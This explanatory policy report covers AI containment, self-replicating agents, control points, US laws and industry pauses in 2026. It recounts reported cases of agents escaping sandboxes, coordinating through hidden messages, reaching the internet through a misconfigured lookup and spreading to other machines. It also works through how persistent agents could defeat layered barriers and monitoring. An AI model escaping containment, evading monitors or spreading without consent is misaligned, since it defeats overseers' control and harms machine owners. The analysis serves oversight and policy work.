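In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was raising the security of its research systems, at "great cost and delays", as its models got better at hacking. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes the result. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, covers it in detail.

OpenAI now trains its most capable models without a live internet connection. Each job runs in a sandbox, which restricts the files and tools the model can use. The sandbox sits inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the job from the physical computer. Network controls around the whole group of machines cut it off from the internet.

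OpenAI continually tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to get through them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes findings that include escapes from reinforced virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between jobs that should have been separate. Biosafety officers also test their seals and filters, but they have to find leaks without help from the organism being contained.

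OpenAI monitors everything its leading models produce during research. If the monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, it automatically stops the job and calls security staff. A central system can stop any research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output also stops if the system itself fails. The system works on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher has not included a stop function.

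The 35 seconds are a small part of the time that matters. On 20 September an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through an internet address lookup system that OpenAI had misconfigured. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. An agent in Palisade's test needed only slightly longer to spread to three further machines. Automatic stopping should remove most of the delay in a similar case, as long as the monitoring detects the behaviour.

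OpenAI moves a model from research to internal use by its employees and then to public release, reviewing the model and its safeguards before each move. During internal use, the model is outside the sealed systems and can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. At this stage it relies more on the model's own good behaviour, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. For its most capable models, it adds tests by outsiders before public release and investigates suspicious accounts afterwards.

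### What has a counterpart in software

Isolation and staged release can be adapted well to AI agents. OpenAI's sealed systems, like a BSL-4 laboratory, use several barriers and control what comes out. AI counterparts to biological containment are less developed.

| In biology | For AI agents | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed laboratory | Training cut off from the internet | In use at OpenAI |
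| Leak tests | Strong models attacking the barriers | In use at OpenAI |
| Approval before a microbe leaves | Review before each stage of release | In use at OpenAI |
| Destroying a culture | Central halt | In use at OpenAI, for models on its own servers |
| Dependence on an artificial nutrient | Access keys that expire | In common use for hosted models |
| | Encrypted weights that only approved hardware can unlock | Available on some AI processors |
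| | Processors that stop without a renewed licence | Proposed |

Like the bacteria engineered in 2015, an agent that copies only its harness depends on something it cannot make, a provider's model. Cloud companies routinely issue access keys that expire within hours. Copies that use such keys stop working unless the provider renews the keys or the agent finds a stolen key or an open-weight model.

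Locking weights to hardware would make the model itself dependent on approved machines. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, have a mode that blocks outside access to the data in their memory and encrypts data moving in and out. They can also prove to a distant computer that they are genuine and running in this mode. A company can store its weights encrypted and send the key only to machines that pass this check. A thief who copied the file then couldn't use it, provided the company protects the key and the hardware has no exploitable flaw.

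The remaining idea is to build processors that need a licence to run, which the maker or a government would renew every few weeks. RAND and the Center for a New American Security, two American research institutes, have published such proposals. A licence would restrict every model on the processor, including open ones, but would not affect the millions of processors that people already own.

A software lock also fails differently from a biological one. Bacteria escape through rare mutations, and each mutant passes the ability to escape only to its descendants. But if one person extracts a model's decrypted weights and posts them online, anyone can download an unlocked copy. Counting how many copies escape in a test, as biologists do with bacteria, would therefore be a poor way to judge how secure the lock is.

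### A captive that can search for a way out

A virus escapes a laboratory when somebody makes a mistake or equipment fails, so biologists can reduce the risk by putting several independent barriers in its way. An AI agent, unlike a virus, can plan its escape by testing each barrier, remembering what worked and continuing from there.

An agent that keeps its progress between attempts can be much more likely to escape than a virus that must pass every barrier at once, as an example with invented numbers shows. If three barriers each have an independent 1% chance of failing on any occasion, the chance that all three fail together and a virus gets out is one in a million, or about one in 10,000 over 100 occasions. If an agent makes 100 attempts at each barrier, with a 1% chance each time, and keeps its progress, it has a 63% chance of getting through any one barrier and about a 25% chance of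 getting through all three.

The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face made this kind of progress, since they left one another messages about what worked. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents got out "despite existing controls". Air and colleagues mention another case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos escaped a sandbox after finding and exploiting real vulnerabilities.

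More barriers still help, especially if any attempt to breach one sets off an alarm. If OpenAI stopped the agent in the calculation after ten attempts at each barrier, its chance of escape would fall from 25% to about 0.1%. Monitoring therefore matters more for AI agents than for microbes. After the break-in, OpenAI likewise concluded that isolation alone could not hold highly capable models. But monitoring is most reliable when a model writes down what it intends to do, which it might stop doing.

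### Connected products and open weights

In biology, the dangerous organism usually stays in the laboratory while something safer leaves it, such as a vaccine or a test result. An AI company sells access to the model itself, and customers want it to browse the web, run programs and use their accounts. A sealed laboratory is supposed to prevent such connections. OpenAI therefore isolates a model most strictly when the fewest people use it, and the isolation disappears as the number of users grows.

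This order makes some sense. A model in early training has not had all its safety training, and researchers may run it on a huge scale. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on a famous mathematical problem about fluids. But the arrangement depends on correctly judging when the model is safe enough to leave containment. A similar judgment was wrong in Beijing, where doctors could trace and isolate the nine patients. A company can withdraw a hosted model in minutes, but it cannot reach copies of other software that the model has already installed elsewhere.

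Sealed systems also make tests less realistic, because a test in a closed network cannot measure how well an agent would find vulnerable machines on the real internet. A developer could build a large imitation network with ordinary defences and people trying to remove the agent. This would give better estimates of R than Palisade's four machines with easy weaknesses, at much less risk than a test on the internet.

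Containment tiers do not work for open-weight models once their developers have published the weights, because anyone can then run them at home without a sandbox or monitoring. It is as if a laboratory mailed live cultures to everyone who asked. Expiring keys and hardware locks do not help, because a model that needs either is no longer open.

A tier system could still govern whether a developer publishes a model's weights. For example, the developer could withhold them if the model copied itself more than a set number of times in a standard test with a good harness. The threshold would have to allow for better harnesses invented later, because a developer can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model but not on published weights.

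### A hazard that no tier can hold

The scientists who warned about mirror life thought that mirror bacteria should not exist even in the best laboratory. The J. Craig Venter Institute's statement *Risks of mirror bacteria* finds "no beneficial application" for them and no biological containment that would offset the risks. Ireland writes that almost all such containment is imperfect. People accept an occasional leak of most microbes, but the argument for keeping an organism out of every laboratory applies when one leak could be irreversible, others could copy the organism without its safeguards, and it offers little benefit to weigh against either danger.

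A leak of today's agents would probably be easier to reverse than a release of mirror bacteria. Every machine that an agent infects has an owner who can wipe it, and software companies can fix a weakness on millions of machines within days. Nobody can do anything similar for soil or wild animals. But some owners never wipe or update their machines. Conficker, a self-copying program released in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers years after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used. An AI agent might also look for new weaknesses when old ones are fixed, which Conficker could not do.

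The argument about copying without safeguards applies fully to open-weight models. For a hosted model, it applies only if somebody steals the weights.

AI agents differ from mirror life most clearly in their benefits. General models are useful to more than a billion people, so refusing to build any model that could copy itself would mean giving up far more than refusing to create mirror bacteria would. But an agent designed to spread without its hosts' consent has hardly any legitimate use outside a test. The argument against creating mirror life applies to such an agent, except that researchers can learn something from running it on an isolated network and then delete it. Biologists could not be nearly as sure that they had destroyed every mirror bacterium.

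No tier would be enough for a general model once its developer published weights that could keep R above 1 against ordinary defences. Strict precautions before publication would not help afterwards, so the developer would have to keep the weights closed. Nobody has measured how many machines on the real internet are as easy to break into as Palisade's test servers, so some public models may already be close to that threshold.

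## Who could impose conditions on AI developers as research funders do on biologists?

An AI company decides for itself how strictly to contain a model and whether to publish its weights. Biologists have less freedom because their funders can set conditions. NIH enforced the Asilomar recommendations largely by writing them into its grants. Nobody has comparable leverage over AI companies, but several businesses and governments control resources that the companies, or a self-propagating agent, would find hard to do without.

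### Why biologists obey their funders

Academic biology depends on a few large sources of money. The federal government paid for about 55% of the $109 billion that US universities spent on research in all fields in fiscal year 2023, and companies paid for about 6%, according to the National Science Foundation's survey of universities. A biologist whom NIH turns down can apply to a charity, but few charities can fund a large laboratory for years.

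Under the U.S. Government policy of July 2026, one scientist's violation may count against the whole institution, which can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A university with hundreds of grants therefore has a strong reason to watch its own laboratories. Withholding money is also easy for the funder, because NIH does not have to prove a crime and can spend the money on someone else's project.

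These conditions can apply abroad. NIH helped pay for Ron Fouchier's ferret experiments in Rotterdam, so it had some say over them. But a funder has no say over work that somebody else pays for, as Genentech showed in the 1970s, and it can't threaten to withhold a grant from someone who doesn't need one. Cuéllar and colleagues call funders' promises on mirror life an important first step, but think governments will eventually need new policies as well.

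### Who pays for AI research

AI companies get their money from sales and investment. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in that year's third quarter. The National Science Foundation spends about $9 billion a year on all the sciences it supports. Anthropic still had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so it needs investors, but it does not need a research grant.

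Public funders pay for little frontier AI development. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024. This share is a rough measure of funding because it counts models rather than money, and almost all of the most expensive models come from companies.

Funders could more easily impose conditions on safety testing. Britain's AISI, which built the RepliBench tests of replication, is part of the government. Fudan University is a public institution, and Palisade Research is a non-profit that relies on donations. Their funders could, for example, require them to test self-copying agents only on isolated networks. No large public funder appears to have set any condition on self-replication. Such a condition would cover universities' academic research, which New York's new AI law exempts. On its own, though, it would restrain safety testers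 but not most of the people who might create self-replicating agents.

### Cloud companies and the screening of DNA orders

If funders cannot set the conditions, suppliers might be able to. They could do so best at a control point, a step that everyone must go through and few suppliers control. Biologists have tried this with companies that make DNA to order.

A customer sends such a company the sequence they want, and the company's software compares it with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA, and can refuse the order. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to do this. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

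Screening is easier to get past than that figure suggests. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who raised the alarm about mirror life, and two colleagues ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with the FBI's approval. They disguised the pieces with simple tricks, and 36 of 38 companies sent them.

At the start of 2026, no US law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. The White House had instead used a funding condition in its 2024 framework, which told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, so that companies would have to screen to keep those customers. In May 2025, President Trump's order on gain-of-function research gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and the office missed the deadline.

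A cloud company could similarly find out who is renting its processors. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large AI training runs, but it had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required cloud companies to identify customers renting enough computing power to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down their computing. The governor vetoed it. As CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out, the laws that California and New York later passed impose duties only on model developers.

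SB 1047 would probably not have caught a small self-propagating agent. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would take a single modern processor about 8,000 years at a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Palisade's smaller agents ran on one processor, and a customer who rents one looks like any student or start-up. To be useful, an identity check on customers would have to cover small orders and be hard for an agent to pass with a stolen or invented identity.

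A DNA company can tell from an order what the customer is getting, but a cloud company that rents out a processor does not know what will run on it, and a spreading agent may use the same weights as thousands of businesses. However, a cloud company can keep watching after the sale and switch off a rented machine that starts probing strangers' computers for weaknesses, whereas a DNA company cannot recall DNA it has delivered.

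How much this would help depends on how many copies rent their machines. Suppose a fraction s of an agent's new copies need a rented machine, and cloud companies stop a fraction d of those before they can spread. The reproduction number (R) then falls to

R × (1 − s × d).

If R starts at 1.5, half the copies rent and the companies stop 90% of those, R falls to about 0.83 and the population dies out. If only 30% rent and the other 70% break into machines, the same checks leave R at about 1.1, and the population can still grow. An agent that can choose between renting and breaking in would tend to use whichever method worked better, so s, the share that rent, would fall as the checks improved.

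### Chip suppliers and the licence rule

Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so the chip supply is a better control point than the cloud market, where many companies rent out machines. The US government already uses this control point. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia's chips in other countries without importing them.

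The rule is meant to limit China's access to computing power. It doesn't directly address self-replication, but it could delay the release of models capable of it. The open-weight models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests came from the Chinese company Alibaba, and developers with fewer chips would probably release capable open models more slowly. Unnamed sources told The Business Times (November 2026) that another Chinese developer, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access to computing power entirely.

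The government can attach terms to a licence, as a funder can to a grant. It could, for instance, require data centres to check their customers or to stop any customer's job on request. But a licence for new chips does not affect an agent that spreads through processors already in use. Suppliers also do not always know where their chips go. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December about the alleged diversion of chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

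### Model providers and sites that host weights

A company that sells access to a model has the most direct power over agents that copy only their harness, because it can close their accounts, much as NIH can withdraw a grant. It could make this a standing condition by banning unapproved copying in its terms of use.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would make leading companies build the means to shut down, slow or suspend their models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could then order companies to use them. This would help only with models on the companies' own servers. Shutting a model down would also cut off every legitimate customer, so a company would want to be able to find and close only the offending accounts.

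Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, have less power to impose conditions. They could refuse to host a model until its developer had tested it for self-replication, or ask people to identify themselves before downloading it. These measures would stop an agent from downloading its own weights from Hugging Face, as some of Palisade's agents did, but not from sending them from the machine it was already on. A developer refused by one site could also use another or publish the file itself.

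### Buyers, insurers and investors

Government agencies could refuse to buy models from companies that fail to meet a safety standard, but they are not yet large enough customers to make developers comply. In July 2025 the US Defense Department offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For Anthropic, $200 million is a little over 1% of what it earned in the third quarter of 2026. A government standard might have more effect if banks and hospitals adopted it too.

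Such a standard also has no agreed test to use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed federal framework that would rely on third-party audits and a condition on government purchases. It warns that both need measures of loss of control that do not yet exist, and that there is no established group of certified assessors. A buyer can ask for results on existing tests such as RepliBench, but a company's model could pass an easy version and still spread.

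Insurers often set conditions for cover, such as installing sprinklers in a factory. But they prefer to cover losses that happen independently, and a spreading agent could damage thousands of policyholders in the same week. In 2025 several insurers, including WR Berkley, sought regulators' permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. If insurers exclude the risk, they have no reason to inspect for it. They would have more influence if the law made developers liable for the damage and barred them from operating without insurance.

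Investors could make safety rules a condition of their money, as research funders do. But many of them compete to invest in the leading companies, and one that demanded costly precautions could lose its place to one that did not. Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI, also rent out computing power. They could therefore threaten to withhold either investment or computing power, but they would lose money by doing so, whereas NIH loses no money when it turns down a dangerous experiment.

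| Who sets the condition | Copies that carry their weights | Copies that rely on a provider's model | Obtaining more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Can stop those on rented machines | Can stop those on rented machines | Can refuse rentals, but not prevent break-ins elsewhere |
| Chip suppliers and licensing | Can slow the development of new models | Little effect | Can limit new processors, but not those already in use |
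| Model providers | Can keep their own weights closed | Can close accounts | No effect |
| Sites hosting open weights | Can stop some downloads | No effect | No effect |
| Buyers, insurers and investors | Only by influencing developers | Only by influencing developers | Only by influencing cloud companies |

No row in the table covers an agent that carries open weights and breaks into other people's machines. Such an agent needs no account, payment or new chip, so no supplier can impose conditions on it. The owners of those machines can still make them harder to break into.

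### What the state laws require

A law can apply to AI developers that no supplier wants to upset. Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced models. All three laws mention loss of control, but none lists self-replication among the risks it defines.

California's SB 53 came first. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The risk must also involve a model doing one of several things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A self-propagating agent could do either of the last two, but the risk would count as catastrophic only if the harm could be that large.

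Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts if it results in death or injury. An agent that copied itself onto a million computers without hurting anyone would not meet that condition, though it might count if the damage passed $1 billion. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

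Under this wording, the loss-of-control clause would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, since nobody reported an injury. The deception clause would have applied only if using a hidden message board counts as deceiving the developer.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions but requires a report within 72 hours. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The shorter deadline matters for an agent that copies itself, because if copies doubled every two days, one copy would become about three in 72 hours and about 180 in 15 days.

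The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also contains something close to a funder's condition. It bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers only who the company is, who owns it and whom to contact, so a company can file one without showing that its model is safe.

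Both laws do impose some duties in advance. Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that includes their methods for protecting unreleased weights. This makes a company's promises legally binding, as NIH did with the promises made at Asilomar. But each company still decides what its framework contains. Anthropic and OpenAI have removed replication from the thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards, and the laws don't require them to restore it.

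The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 23 minutes. A university that lost five years of federal life sciences funding would suffer far more.

Illinois went further by requiring outside audits. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The auditor would notice if a company ignored its own rules on securing weights, but does not have to test whether a model can copy itself. Loss of control again counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury (Crowell & Moring,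 *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

All three laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so they would almost certainly miss the model that spread across four machines in Palisade's test. The 10^26 threshold spares small companies but also leaves out the models that can run on the most machines. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definition. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California applies its law to matter for the rest of the country and abroad.

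### The White House auditors and the bills in Congress

Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September. Their promises include independent audits and protections against models gaining unintended access to systems, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Those protections could cover an agent that takes over other people's machines. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "police yourselves".

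The White House has since set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditors. Reuters (December 2026) reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to check against. The accord gives the government no way to penalize a company that dismisses an auditor or rejects the findings.

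Three bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe one of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as a full licensing system, in which an advanced model needs approval before release. This approval is the nearest equivalent to a funder's decision, and the requirement would apply to a company however it raised its money.

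Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three, but its July version improved on the state laws' definition of an incident. According to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the theft of model weights and loss of control count as incidents even if no one is hurt. An earlier federal draft also dropped the requirement of actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but it left out models that deceive their developers. Under the July wording, a company would probably have had to report agents that escaped a test and broke into another company.

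The SAFE AI Act would intervene earliest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The regulator could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which might include having a person approve each copy an agent makes. The bill would also include civil penalties and let states pass stricter laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

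The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an agent copied itself onto strangers' machines while doing an ordinary task, the owners could seek damages from the developer. Those damages would grow with the number of machines, unlike a $3 million fine. Liability would give insurers a reason to set conditions as well. A separate proposal from Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

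Liability would work less well against a worm that a criminal builds from open weights. The criminal intended the damage, so a court might not treat the damage as an unintended action of the model. Victims may also never find the criminal. Even when an open model acts unexpectedly, its developer may be in another country or have too little money to pay.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | How it treats loss of control | What it requires before any harm |
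|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Report within 15 days if someone is killed or injured | Companies follow their own safety frameworks |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Report within 72 hours, on the same condition | The same, plus a disclosure statement |
| Illinois law | Starts January 2027 | Report within 72 hours, on the same condition | Frameworks and yearly audits from 2028 |
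| White House accord | Voluntary | Promises protection against unintended access | Outside auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill | Counts as an incident even without injury | Minimum requirements for safety frameworks |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developer liable for unintended actions | Government tests and standards |

AI companies are trying to influence what Congress passes, as biologists did in 1977. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. The biologists who lobbied against legislation were still regulated after the bills were defeated because they already had to follow NIH's conditions, but AI companies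 have no funder that imposes such conditions on them.

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Claude models went from usually failing Palisade's tests to usually passing them in half that time.

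## Would rival companies and states keep to a pause?

Congress has not passed any of the bills that would bind every leading American AI developer, and such a law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. For now, a pause would depend on competitors agreeing to hold back, knowing that others might not. Researchers have studied why governments, companies and scientists have sometimes given up or delayed valuable technologies.

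### When restraint has held

*Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay by AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, collects dozens of cases of technological restraint. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons known as "death dust". Maas thinks people underestimate how often governments show such restraint, because they forget the dangerous weapons that nobody built.

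Not all of these cases show deliberate restraint. Maas acknowledges that some governments stopped because a technology looked unworkable or too expensive, and others because of infighting. Concern about risks, treaties or public opinion seems to have been the reason in only a few cases.

The research group AI Impacts looked for cases where the temptation was clearly large. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* covers nuclear power, trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines, and geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the research. But the benefits would be spread across the world, so it is unclear how much any one country or company gave up. AI companies are harder to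 restrain because they can charge for much of the value they create.

Maas names three features that helped earlier restraint but are weak or missing for AI: a long development path with nothing profitable to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike of the technology. These features, the AI Impacts cases and the biological record together suggest five conditions that make a pause easier to keep.

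| Condition | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Gain-of-function research | Mirror life | Self-propagating agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable actors | Met: a handful of laboratories | Partly met: 39 scientists could pause the H5N1 work, but many laboratories can alter other pathogens | Met: nobody can make it yet | Not met: anyone can download a suitable model |
| Small gain from defecting | Partly met: a lead in the race to clone genes, but only for months | Partly met: scientific papers, but few products to sell | Met: chemists can make mirror molecules without it | Partly met: little for ordinary companies, a lot for criminals |
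| Visible violations | Partly met: scientists publish results, but could hide how they got them | Partly met: most results appear in journals, but private laboratories may not have to report | Partly met: a large project is hard to hide, but early warning signs may be few | Not met: copying looks like routine computing |
| High entry cost | Not met: anyone could buy the enzymes | Partly met: the work needs secure laboratories and trained virologists | Met: hundreds of millions of dollars for a fast attempt | Not met: a few dollars an hour |
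| Time before it is possible | Not met: the experiments could start at once | Not met: researchers had made the ferret viruses before they paused | Met: ten years or more by most estimates | Not met: agents have copied themselves in tests since 2025 |

The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments held even though it fully met only one of the conditions that help a pause last, so a short pause can hold under poor conditions. Mirror life meets the conditions best, but nobody can make it yet, so commitments not to make it are untested. A long pause on self-propagating agents would start under worse conditions than any of the biological pauses.

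Mirror bacteria and self-propagating AI agents differ most in the cost of entry. Cuéllar and colleagues estimated that spending $500 million to $1 billion might speed up the creation of mirror bacteria. The model that spread across four machines in tests by Air and colleagues runs on a single processor, which rents for a few dollars an hour. At ordinary rental prices, the machine time for the spread across all four machines cost less than $30.

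The larger figure would cover research, while the smaller one covers running a finished model. Alibaba paid to develop that model and then gave it away. If somebody made a mirror bacterium and shared it, growing more would be cheap too, so the cost of development protects people only until someone publishes the result.

### Two pauses that people confuse

An AI company would lose no customers by promising not to build agents that are meant to spread, because hardly any legitimate business wants such agents. It would be much harder for the company to stop improving its models at programming, finding security weaknesses and working for days without help. Those general abilities make spreading possible, and every leading company sells them.

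A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a company cares only about money. It will keep to a pause if

p × L > g,

where p is the chance that someone catches it breaking the pause, L is the penalty and g is what it would gain. For a pause on spreading agents, g is close to zero for an ordinary company, so even embarrassment may be enough to deter it.

If breaking a pause on general abilities had added 1% to Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the gain, g, would have been $170 million. New York's largest fine, $3 million, would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. A $1 billion penalty would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 17%.

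A pause is also less likely to hold when more companies take part. If each company has a 95% chance of keeping to a pause for a year, and their decisions are independent, there is a 77% chance that five companies all keep to it and a 46% chance that 15 do. In reality the decisions would affect one another, because a company that saw a rival break the pause would have a strong reason to follow, so one breach could end the pause.

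Companies could easily keep to a pause on self-propagating agents, mainly because they would give up so little by signing it. A pause on improving models' general abilities would do more to hinder criminals who build on those models, but the companies would have to give up far more.

### OpenAI's two pauses

The calls to slow AI development in 2026 were mostly about general abilities. OpenAI went furthest, pausing some of its own work twice.

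On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's Astra model might be critically dangerous at hacking. The pause covered OpenAI's latest models intended for release. Afterwards, the company kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The new monitoring requires extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

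Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. The company's own rules had committed it to pausing if a model reached the critical level. So a voluntary rule affected what the company did, even though following it interrupted training.

Anthropic did not join the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company had said four days earlier that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Outsiders had little way to tell whether Anthropic was right. Its own models had gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after someone accidentally gave them internet access. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which made delay more expensive.

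The second pause followed the escape of 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed, so someone had to stop the run by hand. OpenAI then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and then had testers attack the system again. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It planned to abandon the run in which the agent escaped and start a new one.

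The September pause had some of the strengths of the 1974 one, including a defined scope and conditions for ending it. But OpenAI both set the conditions and decided when it had met them. Both pauses were short, and neither required anyone to give up an ability permanently. They show that a company can stop for days or weeks after a frightening incident, which is much easier than staying behind its rivals for a year.

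A company can also benefit from pausing alone. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause. Still, OpenAI says that the pause hurt it competitively and that a company holding back alone can fall behind its rivals (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

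### Slowing down together, and the antitrust suit

If all the leading companies slowed down together, none would fall behind the others. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the leading companies had already signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

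Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

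The suit relies heavily on the executives' public statements. American courts usually want evidence of an actual agreement, and rivals who say or do similar things have not necessarily made one. But a pause requires competitors to discuss dates and limits, and even a weak suit gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its executives out of those discussions. The biologists of 1974 didn't have this problem because they were competing to make discoveries, not to sell products.

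Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation but signed the voluntary accord at the end of September. *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, November 2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

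A joint promise not to build spreading agents should carry much less legal risk. Subscribers would struggle to show a loss, since the companies would not be withholding anything customers pay for.

### What governments have agreed

Governments could require their companies to pause together, which would avoid the antitrust problem. No country wants to require a pause while a rival continues, so most attention has been on the United States and China.

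After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

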